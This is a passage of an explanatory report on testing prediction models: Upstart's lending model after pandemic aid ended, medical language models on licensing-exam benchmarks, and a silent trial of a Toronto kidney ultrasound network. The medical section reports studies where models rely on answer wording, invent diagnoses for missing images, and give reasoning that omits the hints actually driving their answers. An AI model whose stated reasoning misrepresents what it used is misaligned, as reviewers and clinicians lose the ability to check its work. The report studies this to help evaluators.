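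These results are good evidence that the model found information that credit scores leave out, but weaker evidence about returns. Loans made in early 2020 to borrowers with low credit scores earned about 2 percentage points more than similar loans made in 2018, and Di Maggio and colleagues suggest that further training had improved the model. But borrowers made almost all their payments on the 2020 loans during the aid period. The calculation also treated any balance still outstanding in March 2021 as paid off that month, so it left out all later defaults.

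### What happened to the 2021 loans

By March 2022, an analyst at Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares. S&P Global (2022) reports that the analyst did so because loan pools from 2021 were deteriorating faster than those from 2018 through 2020, and because the model had not been through a true recession. The analyst saw Upstart's dependence on outside funding as its biggest risk.

In August, Upstart told investors to expect revenue to fall 25% from the previous quarter because banks and investors had paused or reduced their lending. The company's chief executive, Girouard (2022), argues in a public statement, *Update on Upstart’s Credit Performance and Funding Model*, that the model still separated good borrowers from bad ones, with "five times more precision than FICO", and that the end of government stimulus had raised defaults on most types of loan.

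The statement forecasts that every quarter's loans held by banks from 2018 to 2021 would meet or beat their target return. For investors, who usually bought the riskier loans, it forecasts that 12 quarters would beat the target and five would miss it. An investor who put equal amounts into each quarter's loans could expect 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%. That average overstates the overall return, because Upstart made about two-thirds of the loans in 2021, and equal weighting counts that year as only a quarter of the total.

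In March 2024, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS (2024) reviewed five trusts that hold pools of Upstart loans. Losses were above its original forecasts for the third, fourth and fifth trusts of 2021, but the cushions protecting investors were still large enough. The first trust of 2022 did much worse. The agency had expected it to lose 14.65% of its loans over its lifetime, but it had already lost 21.11%, with 38% of the original balance still outstanding. The agency raised its forecast to 33.75%. It also downgraded one class of notes because the trust had used up its reserve account and its surplus of loans over notes.

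The original 14.65% was the agency's estimate, which may differ from the prediction of Upstart's model. But both Upstart and the agency had to judge how borrowers would behave as aid ended, and the agency's later figure was more than twice as high.

Investors in the 2021 trusts did better than these losses might suggest. KBRA, another rating agency, reports that all the noteholders in the fifth trust had been repaid by May 2025 (KBRA, 2026) and all those in the second by November 2025 (KBRA, 2025).

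### Ranking and level

Girouard's defence and the investors' complaint could both be right. Girouard defended how well the model ranked borrowers, which AUROC measures, while the investors complained about the level of the predicted risks, which calibration measures.

Take two groups of 1,000 borrowers with one-year loans. The model predicts that 5% of the safer group and 15% of the riskier group will default. The lender sets interest rates that would earn it 5% after defaults, assuming that defaulters repay nothing. Then aid ends and both default rates double:

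| Group | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Interest rate | Expected return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 5% | 10% | 10.5% | 5% | −0.5% |
| Riskier | 15% | 30% | 23.5% | 5% | −13.5% |

The model still ranks the groups correctly. With only two scores, its AUROC is

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of defaulters in the riskier group − share of repayers in the riskier group)/2

Three-quarters of the defaulters are in the riskier group both before and after the change. The riskier group's share of repayers falls slightly, from 47% to 44%, so the AUROC rises from 0.64 to 0.66. A lender that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model was as good as before, or slightly better, while losing money on every group.

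Doubling the default rate adds 15 percentage points for the riskier loans but only 5 for the safer ones, so the riskier loans lose far more. This may be why Upstart's banks, which kept the safer loans, fared better than its investors.

In an interview that Upstart published about its adjustment for the economy, co-founder Paul Gu said that every type of borrower was doing better than expected in mid-2021, and that almost every type was doing worse by mid-2022. The 2021 pattern was the warning, because a model that gets better at ranking borrowers finds more of the good ones but does not make every type repay more reliably. An investor who noticed this in 2021 could have recalculated expected returns using default rates from 2019, and again with those rates doubled.

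Aid can also change how borrowers rank by risk. Suppose 15% of hourly workers and 8% of salaried workers normally default, but aid helps hourly workers more and the rates fall to 5% and 6%. A model trained on those months would wrongly rank salaried workers as riskier once the aid ended. Girouard's evidence does not rule this out for Upstart, because it combines loans from all four years. A table covering only the 2021 loans, with payments due after the aid ended, would be a better test.

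Lenders disagreed about what to do with data from 2020 and 2021. According to Breeden, most either left those years out or included them without adjustment. Breeden proposes a correction based on the model

log(p/(1 − p)) = F(age of loan) + H(calendar month) + borrower's characteristics

where p is the chance that a borrower defaults in a given month. The analyst estimates F and H from the whole loan history and holds them fixed. The credit score then has to explain only why some borrowers did worse than others of the same loan age in the same month. H measures how good or bad the month was without using unemployment or any other economic statistic, so it cannot break in the way the 2020 models did.

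On American mortgages from 2020 and 2021, this adjustment raised AUROC by about 0.14. Breeden attributes the gain to better training. But models trained on calm years before the pandemic also improved, and the adjusted models were given the actual value of H for each month of the test. If the test pooled all the months, a model could have scored higher just by distinguishing bad months from good ones, as Zech's combined X-ray network did by recognising the hospital. The improvement in ranking borrowers within the same month may therefore be smaller.

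### Repayment records only for approved borrowers

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affects how a lender trains a model and how anyone compares it with a rival model.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have high credit scores, and 10% of them would default. Another 1,000 have low scores, and 30% would default. The lender approves everyone in the first group but only 500 from the second, choosing people with degrees and steady jobs, 10% of whom default. The default rate among approved borrowers is then 10% in both groups, so the score appears useless in the lender's loan data, even though low-score applicants as a whole are three times as likely to default.

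Something similar may have happened in Upstart's data. Di Maggio and colleagues found that funded borrowers with credit scores of 620 and 660 were equally likely to default. Among applicants Upstart had rejected, however, those with higher scores were clearly less likely to default on their credit cards. Because the two findings involve different kinds of debt, selection may not explain the whole contrast. But selection could explain why credit scores looked so weak in Keltner's and Girouard's comparisons, which also used only approved loans. How much better Upstart's model is across all applicants remains unknown.

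Credit reports give a lender only partial information about the people it rejects. Upstart could check rejected applicants' reports for 12 months after they applied, which is how the researchers knew about the credit cards. These reports show whether someone paid other debts, which may be smaller or cheaper than the loan they wanted. Twelve months is also short for loans that usually run for three or five years.

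A more direct method is to approve a random sample of applicants from just below the cut-off. If a quarter of them default, a sample of 200 would measure the default rate to within about 6 percentage points. If each default loses $5,000, the sample would cost about $250,000 before counting the interest from those who repay. A large lender could afford that, but a sample taken in early 2021 might have made rejected applicants look safe because they were receiving aid too.

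Upstart's growth made the problem more serious. The number of loans rose from nearly 300,000 in 2020 to 1.3 million in 2021. The new borrowers probably included some who were unlike anyone Upstart had previously approved or attracted, and for whom its past loans were a poor guide.

### Aid, the wider economy or the model

Part of the rise in defaults was a return to normal as the aid ended, which would have affected any lender. That alone should bring default rates back to about where they were in 2019, but some figures suggest that Upstart's went higher. An investor's forum post, *UPST delinquency rates?*, compares pools of its loans at the same age. After five months, borrowers were behind on 4.29% of a 2021 pool and 2.33% of a 2019 pool. The post also reports no similar jump in losses at LendingPoint, a competing lender.

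This is weak evidence because the post covers only a handful of pools, and the 2021 pool may have contained riskier loans with higher interest rates. But if LendingPoint's borrowers lost the same aid and their loans did not deteriorate as much, the end of aid cannot fully explain the deterioration in Upstart's loans.

Rising interest rates are another possible explanation. Breeden found that mortgages made from 2022 to 2024 were riskier than earlier ones and attributed this to sudden changes in rates. When borrowing becomes expensive, careful people tend to wait, and those who still apply may need money more than their records show. This would affect many lenders, but a fast-growing online platform might attract more of these applicants than an established bank.

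Upstart's losses probably came from both the end of a temporary condition and a general deterioration, plus a share specific to its own lending that nobody has measured publicly. Measuring that share would require matching Upstart's loans with other lenders' loans made in the same months, at the same age and with similar interest rates. The loan-data company dv01 collects suitable records. Upstart has used them in an internal comparison of loans made from 2021 to 2023, which outside researchers could repeat.

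### Pricing for the state of the economy

In March 2023, Upstart launched the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults on its loans (Upstart, 2023). A value of 1 is the long-run average, and 1.25 means 25% more defaults than that. To calculate the index, Upstart includes the calendar month as an input to a model of missed payments and measures how the predicted risk for the same borrower changes from month to month. Because the model uses missed payments, the index can react months before loans officially default.

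The index also feeds into loan approvals and interest rates. Its effect on the accuracy of the level is roughly

actual defaults / predicted defaults = index during repayment / index assumed when the loan was made

In Gu's example, a lender that assumes 2.0 and experiences 1.8 gets 10% fewer defaults than it predicted. A lender can also underestimate defaults. The index was 1.35 in February 2026 (Upstart, 2026) and 1.50 in the reading published on 3 September (Upstart, 2026). If it stayed at 1.50, loans priced for 1.35 would have about 11% more defaults than predicted. Upstart says it cannot accurately forecast the economy, so the index can correct the price of new loans but not of existing ones.

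The index could also reflect the model's mistakes rather than the economy. The month of a payment is always the month of the loan plus the loan's age, so the effects of a bad month can be hard to separate from those of a bad batch of borrowers. If Upstart began attracting people who were riskier in some unrecorded way, defaults would rise from then on, and the index might show a worse economy. Upstart argues that its thousands of variables control for changes in its borrowers, but they can control only for differences recorded in the data. Calculating the same index from other lenders' loans would help to show whether the economy was responsible.

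The company also changed its funding. Girouard announced in 2022 that Upstart would seek long-term commitments from investors, who until then could stop buying loans at any time. Investors in its trusts now have more protection too. The loss cushion for the most senior notes was 30.95% in the last trust of 2021, according to KBRA, and 66.05% in a trust that KBRA (2026) rated in April 2026. These figures are not exactly comparable because the two classes of notes may not carry the same ratings.

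When the index rose slightly in July and August 2025, the adjustment led the model to approve fewer people and charge higher rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in the third quarter, which Upstart called a "speed bump". The index then eased and stayed between 1.35 and 1.45 from October to January, according to Upstart's activity log (2026).

Upstart's lending continued to grow in 2026, reaching $4.12 billion in the third quarter, 44% more than a year earlier, but daily volume fell by 9% in October and the company cut its profit forecast (Ehsan, *Upstart's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, and Now Its Co-Founder Is Too*, 2026). Gu, now chief executive, blamed the economy for the weaker outlook (StockStory, *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars*, 2026).

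These figures measure demand and funding, and are only weak evidence of the model's accuracy. Evidence on older loans is mildly encouraging, since KBRA raised some of its ratings on Upstart's trusts in 2025 and left others unchanged. Most borrowers from 2026 still have years of payments to make, so investors cannot yet know whether the model priced those loans correctly.

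## Language models that pass medical tests without the evidence

Upstart trained its lending model on repayment records and could retrain it when conditions changed. A hospital that buys a large language model usually cannot train or retrain it. Companies such as OpenAI and Google train these models for many kinds of work, using enormous collections of text and often images. The hospital can send questions and receive answers, but it has no access to the training data or the model's internal numbers. It cannot train ten copies and compare them, as Google's researchers did, or look up the weight the model gives to asthma.

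The evidence for a language model's medical ability is often its exam scores. The best-known exam is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, on which human experts score about 87%. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports scores of 92% to 99% for four recent models, which leaves little room to distinguish them. The same models score 63% to 77% on MedXpertQA, a harder set of questions.

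A model can answer an exam question correctly by working through the case, remembering the question, or picking the option whose wording stands out. Researchers have therefore altered the exams to see how scores change, mostly with contrastive tests like those in Google's experiments. A lower score alone does not show that the model used a shortcut, because the alteration may have made the questions harder or the format unfamiliar.

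### Memorised questions

MedQA is public and widely copied online, so its questions may be in a model's training data. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) looked for signs of this by showing twelve models only the answer options and asking them to write the missing question. Another model judged whether each result matched the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and the weakest on 9.3%.

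A match doesn't prove that the model remembered the question, because distinctive options can help the model guess correctly. A failure to match doesn't prove that the question was new to the model either.

Memorization seems to explain only a small part of the scores. On average, the models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. If all of that advantage came from memorization, losing it on a quarter of the questions would lower a model's overall score by about 2 points (0.25 × 7.4). The real effect could be smaller, since easy questions may also be easy to reconstruct, or larger, since a model may have memorized answers to questions it cannot reconstruct.

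A better control uses questions written after the model's release. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) uses this control to test the calibration of open models, comparing 1,358 questions from the Spanish residency exams of 2018 to 2024 with 194 from the 2025 exam. A lower score on a new exam could still mean the exam was harder, so testers also need human candidates' scores on each exam.

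### Clues in the answer options

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They started with 100 questions and kept the 68 where a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81% to 43%. The two models designed to reason at length before answering lost 9 and 16 percentage points, and the other four lost 26 to 38.

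The researchers interpret the falls as evidence that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. But a model has to rule out every other option before choosing "none", which is harder than recognising a good answer. Exams also usually ask for the best option listed, so a model may choose the second-best treatment when the best one is missing.

One useful control is to add "none" to questions whose correct answer is still there. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) did this with 70 cases, 18 of which had no correct diagnosis among the original options:

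| Model | Chose "none" when it was correct | Chose "none" when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 18 | 0 of 52 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 52 |
| Laya | 9 of 18 | 32 of 52 |

Laya would look best at noticing a missing diagnosis without the last column, which shows that it chose "none" even more often when the diagnosis was on the list. GPT-6 Luna never chose "none" wrongly, so the extra option does not seem to have confused it, but it missed 14 of the 18 cases where "none" was correct. So the weakness that Bedi and colleagues found persists in at least one 2026 model. With only 18 cases, Luna's true success rate when "none" is correct could be anywhere from about 9% to 45%.

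Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options altogether and asked for a written answer. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model on this test, fell from about 90% to 66%. Some of this drop comes from the exams, because a question that begins "which of the following" may have several good answers once the list is gone, and the answer key accepts only one. Asking doctors the same open questions would show how much of the drop comes from the exams.

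Comparing the models is more informative because they were all given the same questions. Larger models led smaller ones from the same developer by an average of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 without them. Some hospitals need a small model that runs on their own computers to keep patient data on site, and multiple-choice scores understate how much performance they give up.

Newer models have largely stopped choosing answers by their position. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, showed GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three example questions whose answer was always B, then asked questions whose answer was not B. The models chose B 1% to 2% of the time. *Medmarks* (2026) also finds that sensitivity to the order of the options tends to be a problem in smaller models.

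The wording of the options still affects which answers models choose. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 306 questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and edited wrong options to reduce the contrast. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points across 17 model configurations. The models chose the edited options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong ones 2.9 points less often. If the questions had simply become harder, errors should have spread across all the wrong options.

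This pattern is good evidence that the models had used the wording to reject those options. The edits could also have made the options more medically plausible, though reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits to be medically valid.

### Questions that need an image

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-5 on 175 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, with and without the images. Clinicians agreed that nobody could answer these questions without the images. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them.

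A standard correction for guessing puts these figures on a common scale. If a model has enough information to answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/5

This gives k = 58% with the images and 22% without them, so more than a third of GPT-5's apparent knowledge did not depend on the images. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusals count as mistakes on the exam, although a clinic would want a model to refuse when the images are missing.

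Gu and colleagues then altered the answer options. GPT-5's results were:

| Change to the options | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| New order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced with "Unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| Two wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The last column is the control. Irrelevant options make a question easier for anyone who can see the picture, so scores with images rose. Without images, scores fell to chance, so the original wrong options must have contained clues. Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, which may make the right one easier to guess, or the model may have seen the same set of options in training. The effect of reordering is less certain, because a difference of 5.7 points is only 10 questions.

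In another test, the team replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. Counting which wrong answers the model gave would help to test this, because a model that struggled to read the new images would make more varied mistakes than one that ignored them and kept giving the old answers.

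*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models with X-rays showing the opposite finding and, as a control, with unrelated images. Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer in 48% of cases when the finding was reversed, 23 percentage points more often than with an unrelated image. The model was therefore using the X-rays, but it kept the same answer in about half of the cases where the answer should have changed.

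The problem persists in models newer than GPT-5. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six sets of questions about images and videos. Without the images and videos, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. On another set of questions with no images attached, leading models confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time.

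When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three question sets. A tester who checks a benchmark by asking a model to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

The strongest evidence that the questions were flawed came from a small text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained it on a large set of chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out a year before the questions did, which makes memorisation unlikely, so the wording must have given away many of the answers.

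They also propose repairing the tests by discarding every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This left 514 of MedXpertQA's 2,000 image questions, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. Those figures exaggerate the problem. With five options, at least one of three models guessing independently at random would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so the procedure would discard about half the set even if every question required the image. It probably also removes the easier questions.

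*Hearsay* (2026) found invented diagnoses in GPT-5.4 and Claude as well. Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time when asked about a "skin mole" with no photograph attached. It always refused when the researchers wrote "skin lesion" instead. A hospital that tested only the second wording would have concluded that the model was safe.

### Changing how a patient writes

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages, rather than exam questions or options, in ways that should not affect the patients' care. They used messages from simulated cancer patients and health questions from Reddit. The nine kinds of change included typos, extra spaces, capital letters, and an uncertain or dramatic ("colorful") tone. Four models, including GPT-4, advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

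Language models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers also resubmitted the unaltered messages and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway. Advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often after an alteration than after a repeat, and 13 points more often after the dramatic rewriting. Wrong advice to manage at home became about 4 points more common. Overall accuracy did not change, so an average score would not have shown these effects.

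The changes in tone are the hardest to interpret, because a small language model rewrote those messages and could have altered their medical meaning, and because a doctor might reasonably treat a frightened patient differently. Extra spaces raise neither problem, because a simple rule inserted them. They still changed the advice about managing at home 6.4 points more often than a repeat did, which is the study's clearest evidence that the models reacted to something irrelevant.

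Clinicians can serve as a control when testing how tone affects a model. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested clinicians and five models on the same altered messages. On one task, clinicians scored 0.82 when the tone was uncertain and 0.75 when it was dramatic. GPT-4o scored 0.79 and 0.74. Three of the other four models also scored lower on the dramatic version, while Llama scored slightly higher. Because clinicians did worse on the dramatic version too, a model's lower score doesn't by itself show that it is using a shortcut. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, so a hospital considering one of those would have to run the test itself.

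### Whether written reasoning shows what a model used

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a doctor might read it to check what the answer depends on. The best recent evidence suggests that this check is unreliable. Afolabi and colleagues added a false hint naming a wrong option to 100 MedQA questions. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. In a separate experiment, deleting a passage that the reasoning had cited changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes, the remaining text may contain the same information. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*,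 changed clinical details such as "acute" to "chronic". In 73% of cases the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the new detail. Clinicians found the original answer still defensible after nearly all the edits they reviewed, so most of the unchanged answers were not errors, but the reasoning described a patient who no longer matched the question. Most of the models in that study were small or old. A reviewer can learn of a problem when the reasoning mentions an improper clue, but the absence of such a mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one.

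### What a hospital can test with outputs alone

None of these tests requires access to the model's internals. A hospital can write pairs of cases that differ in one detail and have clinicians decide beforehand whether that detail should change the advice. Some pairs should differ only in typos or tone, and others in something important, such as a drug allergy. The second kind is needed to catch a model that gives every patient the same advice, since it would pass all the pairs of the first kind.

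The hospital should send each case in a new conversation, unless staff will use the model differently. *Same Facts, Different Updates* compared models that saw an altered case with and without their earlier answer, and reports that this setup affects how they respond. The hospital should also submit the unaltered cases twice:

effect of the edit = share of answers changed by the edit − share changed by repeating the case

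If typos change 19% of answers and repeating the same question changes 12%, the typos account for about 7 percentage points. Even if no answer changes in 100 pairs, the true rate of change could be as high as 3%.

To test how a model handles missing evidence, the hospital can remove an image or laboratory result that clinicians consider essential and count how often the model asks for it or declines to answer. The test should also include complete cases, to catch a model that declines too readily. Current models still have trouble with missing information. *InclusionMed* (2026) scored ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, on eight aspects of their answers. Gathering and clarifying information was the weakest aspect for seven of them, and even the best, GPT-6 Astra, met only 74% of the criteria. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about patient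 records, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76 when the right answer was "yes" and 0.67 when the record lacked the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly the same in both cases (0.74 and 0.73).

The hospital should check the exact output that its software will use. In one part of the *Hearsay* study, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with text acknowledging that there was no image, but Claude filled in the diagnosis field anyway. A record system that copied only that field would lose the warning.

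Models should also be tested with partly missing evidence, since blurred photographs are more common than absent ones. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) damaged images step by step and gave MedGemma, Google's medical model, the option of saying it did not know. At the level of damage the researchers treated as the breaking point, the model still gave a diagnosis for 65% of eye photographs with added noise and 16% of blurred ones. It almost never abstained on skin photographs. A hospital therefore needs to test the model on each kind of damage its own equipment produces.

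Removing evidence can also reveal what a model ignores. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that removing the main complaint from a patient's triage information affected how closely models' urgency ratings agreed with the reference ratings, but removing later parts had almost no effect. Clinicians would have to rate the same shortened cases to establish whether the missing parts should have mattered.

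Evaluators should compare a model's results with and without the evidence case by case. *JMed48k* (2026) does this for 2,579 Japanese exam questions, separately counting the questions a model answered correctly only with the image and those it answered correctly only without it. If a model gets 70 of 100 cases right with the image and 65 without it, the image might have corrected 5 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 20 and spoiled 15. In the second situation, a hospital should find out what the 15 cases have in common.

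A hospital can best guard against memorised questions by testing the model on its own unpublished cases from after the model's release, written in the form its staff would use. It should cut off each record at the point where the model would give advice, to avoid the kind of label leakage that inflated the first Epic sepsis model's scores. If the cases include images, testing the model without them shows how much it can infer from the referral text alone.

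Some doctors should diagnose a sample of the same cases without seeing the recorded diagnosis. If they also do badly, the records may lack the information needed for a diagnosis, and the hospital should not blame the model alone.

The results apply only to the model version the hospital tested. Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the exact model identifier and time of every request because providers update hosted models without notice. A hospital can do the same, and keep its pairs and local cases private so it can reuse them on the next version.

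## A kidney ultrasound model tested silently before use

A model that does well on a hospital's stored cases can still fail on live data, because the files may arrive in another format or with parts missing. A silent trial can reveal such problems because the model scores patients as they arrive, while its output is hidden from staff. Mass General Brigham ran one on Epic's sepsis model. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, a silent trial showed that a kidney ultrasound model with an excellent held-out score had become useless.

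### A fall from 0.90 to 0.50

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that develops when urine does not drain properly. It usually goes away on its own, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. To identify them, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months, often for several years. Some children also have invasive tests with catheters and radioactive tracers. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes a neural network that predicts from the ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery.

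The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and held out a random fifth for testing. From August to December 2020, a separate research team then ran the network on 523 scans from 150 children at the clinic. The clinicians did not see the predictions. The table shows the results for the versions that used only images, and for one that also used the child's age and the side of the kidney:

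| Version | Test data | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-out fifth | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| File format corrected | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Format corrected, more training data | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

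In the first silent trial, the original network flagged every kidney. Its AUROC was 0.50, with a margin of error that rounded to 0.00, which suggests that it gave almost every image the same score. Clinicians would soon have noticed this failure in daily work. A fall to an AUROC of 0.75 would have been much harder for them to notice, but the silent trial would have measured it just as well.

Testing on newer patients had not revealed the problem. *Predicting Obstructive Hydronephrosis Based on Ultrasound Alone*, the team's 2020 paper on the model, reports an AUROC of 0.93 on a prospective test set (one collected after the training data). The researchers may have prepared those images the same way as the training images.

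### Finding the cause

The team first suspected a change in the patients. Children in the silent trial were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and 42% of obstructed kidneys were on the right side, up from 36%. But giving the network each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. Setting all the ages to zero raised the AUROC only to 0.57, and doing the same with the side raised it to 0.54.

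The mix of ultrasound machines had changed even more. Philips machines produced 60% of the training scans but only 23% of those in the silent trial, where most came from Toshiba machines. The network recovered without any correction for this change, which would otherwise have been a plausible explanation too.

The cause was a difference in the image files. The model was trained on JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, while the silent trial used PNGs, which keep all of it. Giving the new images the same cropping and other preparation as the training images did not help. When the team also saved them as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.84. Kwong and colleagues do not establish which property of the files mattered.

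If all the training images were JPEG files, the format could not have indicated which kidneys were obstructed, so it was not a shortcut. The network had come to depend on a property that all the training and held-out test images shared.

The score of 0.84 is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the team had used the same scans to find the fault. Better evidence comes from the second silent trial, which tested the retrained network on 711 new scans from 202 children. Only 75 of the new scans showed an obstructed kidney, and the network still raised many false alarms, so about one in five of its flags would have been correct.

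Kwong and colleagues also compared results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code, using a version of the network that included age and side. They report that it flagged more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group. But the second trial included only six scans of an obstructed kidney in girls. The network flagged all six, which could have happened by luck even if its true rate were as low as 54%. They also report that the network cleared more than half of the other kidneys in every group, although their figure for swelling on the left side is 48%.

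Another limitation is that the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. A network can score well by learning when Toronto's surgeons operate, and it would then do worse at a hospital where surgeons wait longer.

Later work extended the testing to other hospitals. *AI Tool Transforms Hydronephrosis Diagnosis* (Cincinnati Children's, 2024) reports that a model called the Hydronephrosis Severity Index was more than 90% accurate across several North American children's hospitals. A rule that cleared every kidney would have been 89% accurate in the second Toronto trial, so hospitals also need to know how many obstructed kidneys the index misses.

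### How to run a silent trial

There is no standard procedure. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes an international review that found large differences in how researchers run silent trials. Some measured things of no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The researchers are now preparing guidance. Until it appears, a hospital could proceed as follows:

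1. Freeze the model, its alert threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. In Toronto, the fault lay in the preparation of the images, so freezing the network alone would not have been enough.
2. Write down what result would permit use, before anyone sees a prediction.
3. Run the model on every eligible patient, using the same data connections as in real use. Record delays, missing inputs and patients for whom it produces no score.
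4. Hide the scores from everyone involved in treatment, including in any part of the medical record they can open.
5. Have people who have not seen the scores determine each patient's outcome. If the outcome depends on a doctor's decision, ask a second specialist to review a sample.
6. Compare the results by patient group, machine and site, and report how many patients with the condition each group contains.

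The second step prevents the team from deciding afterwards that a disappointing result is good enough. Suppose the Toronto researchers had required the network to flag at least 90% of obstructed kidneys and clear at least 50% of the others. Even after the format correction, it would have failed the first trial, where it cleared 26%. It would have narrowly passed the second, where it cleared 52%. The margin of error ran from 48% to 56%, so a stricter rule that the whole range be above 50% would have kept the trial going.

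A team that changes the model after a failure needs new patients for the next test, as in Toronto. Otherwise the team can keep adjusting the model until it happens to fit the patients it was already tested on.

The trial also gives the hospital time to check practical matters. Kwong and colleagues found that new users could get a prediction in less than a minute. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care.

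Silent trials may need approval even though they do not affect treatment. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that American ethics boards can usually review them faster, but must decide whether the software is a medical device. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial that British National Health Service hospitals could approve as a service evaluation. The results helped the team configure the software and prepare its safety documents.

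### How many patients it takes

The length of a silent trial depends mainly on how often the condition occurs:

months = events needed / (patients per month × share with the condition) + months until the outcome is known

A common rule is to externally validate a prognostic model on data with at least 100 events, meaning patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. The rule comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset.

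The first Toronto trial included 150 children in five months, or 30 a month. Of these, 30% had an obstructed kidney, which gives nine events a month. The table shows how long it would take to collect different numbers of events at that rate, and how precisely they would measure the share of obstructed kidneys the model flags if the true share is 90%:

| Children with an obstruction | Months of recruitment | Margin of error |
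|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3 | ±11 percentage points |
| 100 | 11 | ±6 percentage points |
| 200 | 22 | ±4 percentage points |

The first row matches the second Toronto trial, which had 28 such children. Several had more than one scan, but the researchers treated every scan as independent, so their published margins of error are probably too narrow. If surgeons typically took another year to decide whether to operate, each trial in the table would last a year longer.

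Results for small groups take even longer. About a quarter of the obstructed kidneys in the first trial belonged to girls. At that rate, a hospital would need nearly four years to collect 100 events among girls. Four hospitals of the same size could together collect 100 events overall in about three months, but each would contribute only 25, too few to show whether the model works at every site.

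*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) treats such rules as a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 small validation studies of a COVID-19 model whose predictions were correct by design. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom became seriously worse. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated rate of becoming seriously worse ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. A hospital with a sample that small could easily reject a well-calibrated model or accept a poor one. Riley and colleagues offer free software that calculates the required sample size from the expected event rate, the expected AUROC and the desired precision.

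### What a silent trial misses

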